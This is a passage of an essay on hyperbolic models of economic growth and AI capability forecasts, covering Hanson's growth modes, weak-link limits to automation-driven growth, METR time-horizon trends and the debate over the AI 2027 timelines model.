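All this assumes that growth sped up as the economy got larger before 1880. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), instead treats history as three periods of exponential growth, each over a hundred times faster than the last.

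| Growth mode | Output doubles every | Largest part of the economy from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In Hanson's model, an extra parameter for each transition determines how abrupt it is. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, and the fitted transition from hunting to farming is sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, and the fitted transition between them is so slow that its midpoint falls in 2020.

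Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison favors his model because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. His model also fits recent growth poorly. At the midpoint of a transition, its growth rate is the average of the old and new rates, which gives about 5.5% for 2020, while actual growth over the previous two decades was about 3.5%.

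If Hanson is right, there is no sequence of ever-faster doublings of the growth rate to extrapolate. The growth rate could stay near its present level for decades and then double seven or eight times in a single transition, passing 30%. Today's growth rate would not help predict when that happens. Hanson guesses the date by assuming that the industrial mode lasts for as many output doublings as one of the earlier modes did. His preferred version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when he revised the paper. If the next jump in the growth rate is as large as earlier ones, output would double every one to three weeks afterwards.

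Ben Garfinkel also doubts that growth accelerated smoothly. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he examined several data sets, including archaeological ones that he believes economists had not analysed before. He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A single transition would fit the data at least as well.

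Much of Garfinkel's case concerns the quality of the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better-grounded data sets are, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel also notes that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data, as the β of 3 above illustrates.

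A long reply on the same page accepts part of this. Its author agrees that the estimate of world population in the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more. An error of 1.5, spread over the next 1,500 years, changes average growth by 0.027 percentage points a year, which is about the growth rate usually estimated for 5000 BCE. The supposed acceleration between the two periods could therefore result from an error in that one estimate.

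The reply then argues that losing these figures should make us less certain, but no more inclined to believe that growth came in jumps. The idea of separate revolutions comes from the same kind of guesswork as the figures, and a model with several growth modes has more parameters that can fit noise. In the archaeological series, the breaks fall at different dates in different places, which is what random variation around a continuous trend would produce. The growth rate also kept rising after 1500, the period with the best data, so two exponentials joined at a point fit that period badly.

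Davidson points out that one slow transition would also make growth rise over the four centuries after 1500, so that rise doesn't settle the question. He gives more weight to Kremer's finding about five regions that had little or no contact until about 1500. Their levels of technology in 1500 were in exactly the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE, as expected from the feedback between people and ideas. The probability of such a match by chance alone is 1 in 120. But Eurasia, for example, may have had both more people and more advanced technology because it had better plants and animals to domesticate.

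Davidson concludes that the feedback probably mattered a great deal, though something else also changed around the Industrial Revolution. That seems about as much as the evidence can support. We have reason to take the mechanism seriously, but not to assume that the exponent will still be 0.55 if the feedback returns.

### Machines in place of people

Davidson's case for explosive growth this century depends on AI restoring the loop. If AI systems could replace workers in both production and research, more output would lead to more AI systems, then more ideas, and then more output. A richer economy can build more computers, just as it could once feed more people.

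In the simple model, AI that replaces labour lowers f. With β at 3, growth would not begin to accelerate until f had fallen from two thirds to below one third. For that to happen, machines would have to take over tasks that now earn more than half of all labour income.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to do all the work of production, including making more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this increase, but might not be enough to cause it on its own.

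How far growth would rise depends on how productive the machines are. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, that its capital is worth about two and a half years of output, and that 5% of the capital wears out each year. If machines could do everything, but a given amount of capital still produced only as much as it does now with workers, capital and output would grow by 3% a year (20% divided by 2.5, minus 5%), which is no faster than today. If the same capital produced twice as much, growth would be 11%. Growth would stay at that higher rate, and would keep rising for as long as technology improved. In an economy that needs workers, doubling productivity makes people richer once, and then growth returns to its old rate.

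*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors that make one another more productive. It distinguishes a technological loop, in which better technology in one sector speeds up research in others, from an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if neither would alone.

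Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation model with a similar purpose. It combines a model of AI development based on computing power, a model of automation, and a semi-endogenous growth model. Investment responds to returns, and changing it rapidly is costly. Users can choose their own assumptions, so the model is better suited to comparing scenarios than to judging which is likely.

### Tasks that still need people

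The main objection is that machines might take over most tasks but not enough of them. Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks weak links. They take their name for the general idea from Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, which says that one bad part can ruin a product however good the rest are. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seal that failed in the space shuttle Challenger.

The strength of this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of some tasks still gives a finite output. If machines did a set of tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, output would rise to

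(1/share left)^(σ/(1−σ))

times its present level, where "share left" is the fraction of GDP that goes to all the other tasks. Software is about 2% of GDP. With σ at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, free and unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth. Spread over ten years, that is less than two percentage points of extra growth a year.

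These gains are far smaller than the hyperbolic law requires. An economy that starts at 3% growth with B at 0.55 has to become 53 times as large before growth reaches 30%. Unlimited machine productivity in 95% of the economy would multiply output by only 3.6 if σ is 0.3. For automation alone to multiply output by 53, the tasks still done by people would have to make up only about one ten-thousandth of today's GDP. If σ were 0.75, those tasks could make up more than a quarter.

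Jones and Tonetti's formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, although workers whose old jobs had disappeared could move into those tasks and increase that output. Even so, much of the disagreement about AI and growth is over σ and how many tasks machines will never learn to do.

The simple model above held f constant. With σ below 1, f rises as the automated tasks become abundant and cheap, because people spend a growing share of their income on everything else. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in the US private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%.

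Jones and Tonetti got the task figures by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". Their main result is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1.

The steadiness of US growth provides simpler evidence. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's latest article, points out that income per person kept growing at about 2% a year through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. This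 is good evidence that partial automation doesn't accelerate growth, but much weaker evidence about full automation, because people have always been needed for the remaining tasks.

### How far apart the forecasts are

In a draft they describe as preliminary, Jones and Tonetti built their estimates into a model in which automation leads to new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. In the first of their two cases, AI continues the historical pattern of the private business sector, and growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. Whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people makes no visible difference for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth statistics which outcome was coming until about 2100.

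In the second case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, exceeds 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The hyperbolic formula allows a rough comparison of the slow and fast cases. In the slow case, 1/g falls by about 0.2 a year, as it would with a B of 0.2. In the fast case, it falls by about 0.6 a year between 2030 and 2040, close to the rate implied by Roodman's B of 0.55. Jones and Tonetti's fast case therefore resembles a return of the historical feedback, starting from a higher growth rate than today's.

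In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor gives Jones and Tonetti's fast case as 13% growth by 2040, but expects at least 30% by then on the grounds that automation will come earlier than they allow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to their views on bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks quickly enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth can accelerate, but only after the vast majority of the weak links are gone. Both sides therefore accept that near-complete automation could produce very fast growth, and they disagree mostly about how long it would take.

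Most forecasters expect little change in growth soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

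If the hyperbolic law applied, starting at 2.5% growth rather than 2% would bring 30% growth 18 years closer when B is 0.55. But if a larger economy no longer speeds up growth, the rate would stay at 2.5% or fall.

### A restart in 2040

If the feedback is currently broken, explosive growth arrives a time T after the feedback resumes, with T calculated from the growth rate at that point. The table shows the year in which annual growth would pass 30% if AI restored the feedback at the start of 2040, a date chosen only for illustration.

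| Growth rate when the feedback resumes | 30% growth if B = 0.55 | 30% growth if B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2124 | 2086 |
| 3% | 2094 | 2070 |
| 10% | 2052 | 2046 |
| 20% | 2043 | 2041 |

With growth at 3% and the historical exponent, explosive growth comes 55 years after AI restores the feedback. If the feedback is stronger, with an exponent B of 1, the wait is 30 years. If automation first raises growth to 10%, the wait is 12 years even with the historical exponent.

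A pause in the feedback can delay explosive growth by more than the length of the pause itself. If growth stayed at 3%, each year of the pause would delay explosive growth by one year. But in the semi-endogenous models, growth fades as population growth slows. If growth has fallen to 2% by 2040, explosive growth comes 30 years later than it would have from 3%, in addition to the length of the pause.

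A one-off gain in output is also very different from a jump in the growth rate. Suppose free cognitive work raised output by 18% in 2040, as in Jones and Tonetti's calculation. Under the law with B at 0.55, an 18% larger economy grows about 10% faster, so growth would rise from 3% to 3.3% and the date would move from 2094 to 2089. The economy would have to grow to more than eight times its size to reach 10% growth through size alone. For growth to jump to 10% in a short time, the constant s in the law would therefore have to more than triple, so that an economy of any given size would grow more than three times as fast as before.

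The reply to Garfinkel suggests how such a jump might happen. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about five percentage points to overall growth once it made up a tenth of the economy, and about ten points a year or two later. Overall growth would change little while the automated part was small, then rise quickly. The weak-links argument is that the automated part may never make up a tenth of the economy, because the price of its output falls as fast as the quantity rises. Hanson, who does expect jumps, notes that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them.

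For growth to reach 30% within five years of a restart, it would have to be about 16% at the restart if B is 0.55, or about 12% if B is 1. If growth started from 3%, B would have to be 6, about eleven times Roodman's estimate and almost five times the highest value Kremer found for population.

In a simple simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. An economy that started at 3% growth and followed the hyperbolic law would need a B of about 5.6 to match that. The simulation is calibrated to AI progress, which is much faster than economic growth, and its feedback loops run through research as well as total output. Its speed therefore comes from assumptions about AI research, and a hyperbolic curve fitted to past world output can't confirm or rule them out.

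## Shrinking doubling times in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress often use a different form of the hyperbolic law, in which each doubling of some measure of capability takes a fixed fraction, q, of the time the last one took. If q is 0.9 and the first doubling takes ten months, the next takes nine and the one after that about eight. The doubling times add up to 100 months, at which point the measure becomes infinite.

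Output doublings under the hyperbolic law behave in the same way, since each takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last. The two descriptions match when

B = −log₂(q)

If the first doubling takes d₀, the modeled quantity becomes infinite after d₀/(1 − q). The table gives the exponent and this time for several values of q.

| Each doubling's length, relative to the last (q) | Scale exponent (B) | Time to infinity, in first doublings | Doublings needed to halve the doubling time |
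|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 20 | 13.5 |
| 0.92 | 0.12 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Roodman's B of 0.55 for world output corresponds to a q of 0.68. AI forecasters have mostly used values near 0.9, so capability in their models accelerates much less with each doubling than output does in Roodman's model. They still project earlier dates because AI capability doubles in months, while world output takes about twenty years to double.

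When q is close to 1, small changes in it greatly change the time to infinity. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles that time, and if q is 1, the projection does not reach infinity at any finite date.

### What METR measures

Most of these forecasts extrapolate a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. The system usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

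To estimate a horizon, METR first times skilled people on a set of software tasks, or estimates how long they would take. It then runs the AI system on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This β is unrelated to the one for research difficulty in the previous section. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the system succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks and 80% of the 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

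An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's daily work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually score them. METR also compares its human times to those of a new hire or contractor, who knows little about the project.

### Three doubling times from the same data

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

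If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, these figures imply that the horizon becomes infinite in 5.4, 3.6 and 2.4 years, respectively. The projected date therefore depends on the forecaster's choice of window, just as the date for GWP depends on the choice of starting growth rate.

The next table shows how long it would take to reach two finite horizons, a month of work (167 hours) and a year of work (2,000 hours). It starts from 320 minutes, METR's January estimate for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5.

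| Doubling time at the start | A month of work, q = 1 | A month of work, q = 0.9 | A year of work, q = 1 | A year of work, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.2 years | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 131 days | 1.8 years | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 196 days | 2.7 years | 2.2 years | 4.6 years | 3.2 years |

For a horizon of a month, the window matters about three times as much as the shape of the curve. Switching from the longest window to the shortest moves the projected date 1.2 to 1.5 years earlier, while letting the doubling times shrink moves it at most half a year earlier. For a horizon of a year, the shape matters more than it does for a month, but still less than the window.

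The projected date also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, and the projection would reach infinity in 3.0 years instead of 2.4. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR considers the new set better, but notes that it probably measures a slightly different trend.

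### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. One of its supporting documents, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* extrapolates METR's 80% horizon, which was then 15 minutes.

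Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic thought the horizon might grow exponentially, but they gave probabilities of 45% and 40%, respectively, to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (q = 0.9). Their median for the first doubling, starting in March 2025, was 4.5 months. With that median, the horizon on this curve becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. Their 80% range for the first doubling was 2.5 to 9 months, which gives dates from April 2027 to September 2032.

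The model uses the curve only until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median for that threshold was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years, 80 times as long. On the shrinking curve, this disagreement moves the date by only 8 months, because the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 29 months and Lifland's after 37. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the horizon would reach them after 45 and 73 months, a gap of 28 months.

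These dates leave out another source of acceleration. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed for all their curves that AI systems would increasingly speed up AI research, so even their "exponential" case accelerated.

### A starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the model. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, turned the verbal description of the curve into an equation, which in the notation used here is

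H = H₀ (1 − t/T)^(−1/B), with T = d₀/(1 − q)

H₀ is the starting horizon and T is the time to infinity. Von Foerster's formula for world population has the same form. T doesn't depend on H₀, so changing the starting horizon doesn't change the date when the horizon becomes infinite.

This struck titotal as a strange property for a forecast. A Reddit user had tested it by running the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

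Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. On the median shrinking curve, these take 44 of the 45 months, and the infinitely many remaining doublings happen in the last month. The curve therefore implies that an AI system that could do nothing useful would pass every human threshold about three and a half years later.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the algebra but rejects the test. It argues that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, rather than on the date. If the horizon started lower, the first doubling should take longer, so that the doubling time would fall to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reached 15 minutes. With q at 0.9, a system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would then need 16 years for its first doubling, and its horizon would become infinite after 163 years.

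The hyperbolic law explains both results. The time to infinity is 1/(Bg₀), so the starting size Y₀ affects it only through the starting growth rate, g₀ = sY₀^B. The 15-nanosecond test lowers Y₀ but keeps g₀ fixed, which requires an enormous increase in s. This amounts to assuming that a nearly useless system improves as fast as a useful one. The forecasters keep s fixed, as Roodman does, so g₀ falls along with Y₀. Davidson's adjustment of Roodman's model changes s.

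The reply deals with the nanosecond example, but the forecast is still fully sensitive to the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes nine months rather than 4.5, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months rather than 45, whatever its starting value. An error in the starting horizon alone matters much less. If the true horizon in March 2025 had been 7.5 minutes, with the same first doubling time, it would have reached Jurkovic's threshold less than two months later than forecast.

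### Why the doublings might shrink

A second criticism was that Lifland and Jurkovic had little reason to choose this curve. They had fixed q at 0.9 with no uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. Nor was there enough evidence in METR's data to choose between curves. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the same eleven points and found almost no difference in fit. Yet by 2030 the horizon had become infinite on one curve, where each doubling was 8.4% shorter than the last, and had reached only a few months on the other.

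The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and said that its case rests mainly on two conceptual arguments. One is that an AI system that can do everything human experts can, at least 80% of the time, has an infinite 80% horizon by definition, because no task is too long for it. If such a system is ever built, the horizon must become infinite by a definite date, which cannot happen under exponential growth.

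titotal doubted that horizons should be infinite, since people could accomplish a great deal in a thousand years. Much of this disagreement comes from the word "horizon". The forecasters measure a task by how long people take, so an infinite horizon requires only that AI keep up with people on tasks of every length. It doesn't require AI to solve problems of unlimited difficulty. They also allow for an AI system whose success rate falls below 80% on extremely long tasks, in which case its horizon would be very large but finite.

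Even if the horizon becomes infinite, the definition doesn't determine when its doubling times start to shrink. The horizon could grow exponentially for years and then faster than exponentially shortly before AI matched people at everything. The forecasters consider this possible but expect a more gradual change.

They also argue that moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas moving from one-year to two-year tasks mostly takes better planning and more skill in dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Those skills apply to almost any long project, so an AI system that improves at them should get better at many long tasks at once. titotal had argued the opposite for the models of the time, which learn from large numbers of examples, because far more examples and tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones.

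Lifland estimated q from his intuition about how hard different jumps seemed. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave a q of about 0.93. Comparing that second step with the step from one year to four years gave about 0.7. If he is right, q isn't constant. Doubling times would shrink slowly at first and then quickly, and a date projected from a fixed q of 0.9 would rely on a curve that is wrong at both ends. He calls these estimates weak evidence, but he has little other evidence.

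### What the later models changed

In May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, Lifland revised the model. He gave the shrinking curve a lower chance of applying at the start and a higher one at long horizons, and he added uncertainty about how fast doublings shrink. The largest change, which took better account of diminishing returns to research effort, moved his median date for a superhuman coder by 13 months. The revisions and the later correction of a programming error that titotal had found moved that median from August 2027 to November 2029.

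The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model in December. It ties the horizon to effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Each doubling of the horizon needs a smaller proportional increase in effective compute than the last, with a median ratio of 0.92 between successive increases.

This separates how much effective compute must grow for each doubling of the horizon from how fast it grows, which a curve drawn against time combines. If effective compute grows at a steady percentage rate, each doubling also takes 0.92 times as long as the last. If that growth slows because chips or investment run short, doubling times can stop shrinking even though each doubling still needs a smaller percentage increase in effective compute than the last. If AI speeds up research, doubling times can shrink faster.

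The new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. Most of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help with research before coding is fully automated.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Lifland cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo cut his to 4 months. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that companies would choose over all their human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

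The formula gives a similar shift. With q at 0.92, each doubling takes 92% as long as the one before, and the curve reaches infinity after 12.5 times the length of the first doubling. Cutting the first doubling from 5.5 months to 4 therefore brings that date about 19 months closer. This is only a rough check, because the full model has many other parts and the forecasters updated other inputs at the same time. A later update from the AI Futures Project moved the dates only slightly earlier.

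### Software that improves software

Doubling times could also shrink because AI does the research that improves AI. Tom Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* examines this possibility for AI systems that improve their own software without additional computing power.

The size of the feedback depends on a parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research each year. But improvements also get harder to find. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last.

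If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much effort as the last, and the AI systems work twice as fast, so the doubling time never changes. If r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.41 times as much effort and 71% as long. In general,

q = 2^(1/r − 1), and B = 1 − 1/r

Doubling times shrink only if r is above 1. 1/r corresponds to β in the growth models, which measures how quickly research gets harder. The condition is simpler here because better software raises research effort directly, without first raising output in the rest of the economy.

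The table shows what different values of r imply if the first doubling of software takes six months.

| Doublings of software per doubling of cumulative effort (r) | B | q | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 1.35 | Never |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Never |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 15 years |
| 1.18 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

A q of 0.9 corresponds to an r of only about 1.18. Near this value, a modest error in r can determine whether a forecast predicts an explosion. For example, an estimate of 1.1 ± 0.2 for r is consistent with doubling times that either shrink or grow.

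The calculation also assumes that research speeds up in full proportion to software. AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking, and better software may not help equally with both. If doubling the efficiency of software raised useful research by only 41%, or half a doubling, then r would have to exceed 2 for each doubling to take less time than the last.

The AI Futures Project expects computing power for experiments to become the bottleneck once AI has automated coding, so it focuses on what it calls research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Its condition for shrinking doubling times is that taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, which resembles the condition r > 1. As the project describes it, Davidson and Houlden instead judge the feedback mainly from trends in how efficiently AI systems reach a given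 level of performance.

Simulations of the project's model produce outcomes ranging from an explosion lasting months to one that stalls until more computing power is available. With Lifland's settings, the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year was 26%. He raised it to 30% after considering factors outside the model. Progress in the model levels off at the limits of intelligence, so r cannot stay above 1 forever.

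### A bend in the trend or a hyperbola

METR's doubling times get shorter when estimated from more recent data, falling from 196 days to 131 to 89. Hyperbolic growth would produce this pattern, but so would a single speed-up around 2024.

If q has been constant, the three figures constrain it. With q at 0.9, the doubling time falls by about 37 days a year. If it had been 89 days in January 2026, it would have averaged about 129 days since the start of 2024, much longer than the 89 days METR found for that period. To average 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024, the curve would need a q of about 0.8, but then the horizon would have become infinite by the middle of 2026. The comparison is rough, because METR fits its trends through individual models, but it counts against a single hyperbola through the whole series. It doesn't rule out one that began recently or has yet to begin.

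METR found in its original paper that an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola for models released between 2019 and March 2025. That comparison ended before most of the recent acceleration, and titotal's fits show that a gently accelerating curve can also follow the early data closely.

A plausible cause of a single change of pace is reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. AI companies began using much more of it around 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, progress will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A company can quickly raise that share from 1% to 50%, but to expand the training much further it must then increase its total spending. Moving to a new method like this gives a burst of faster doublings without any feedback from AI to AI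 research.

The two explanations are hard to separate with so few models. METR's January table lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The next table shows the results of drawing a curve from each version of GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and extending it to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

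| Starting point | Projected horizon if doubling times stay constant | Projected horizon if each doubling takes 10% less time | METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.0 hours | 4.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 5.0 hours | 11 hours | 5.3 hours |

The shrinking curve comes closer to METR's estimate when the projections start from the March version, but the exponential comes closer when they start eight months later, from the November version. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.8 to 12.2 hours and includes all four projections, so the estimate doesn't rule any of them out.

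The models of early 2026 were ahead of the long-run trend. A METR researcher notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that extending that trend from Opus 4.5 gave a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already 12 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that doubling times in 2025 were roughly 3.5 months and describes the jump at the start of 2026 as big but unreliably measured.

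METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how far to trust that jump. A statistical mistake that METR corrected in March had inflated recent horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven. Other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve lower recent horizons by up to 35%.

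Many of these alternatives lower the newest horizons more than the older ones. One reason is that METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are noisy, so the tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than estimated. Overstating the horizons of only the most capable models makes an exponential trend appear to speed up. At a doubling time of 89 days, overstating the latest horizon by a factor of 1.7, as the public tasks may have done for Opus 4.6, adds about two months of apparent progress.

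A broader measure of capability might not accelerate even if the time horizon's doubling times are shrinking. The AI Futures Project expects Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, to rise in a straight line as effective compute grows exponentially, even if the time horizon accelerates. The two can differ because the time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. But the index could also rise faster each year if AI speeds up AI research by a growing amount.

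METR's series can no longer do much to settle whether doubling times are shrinking. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Extending the curves from the November version of GPT-4 to October 2026 gives a horizon of 33 hours if doubling times are constant, and about 1,240 hours, or more than seven months of work, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A measurement off by a factor of five could still distinguish the two, but none of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks in its January set that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five.
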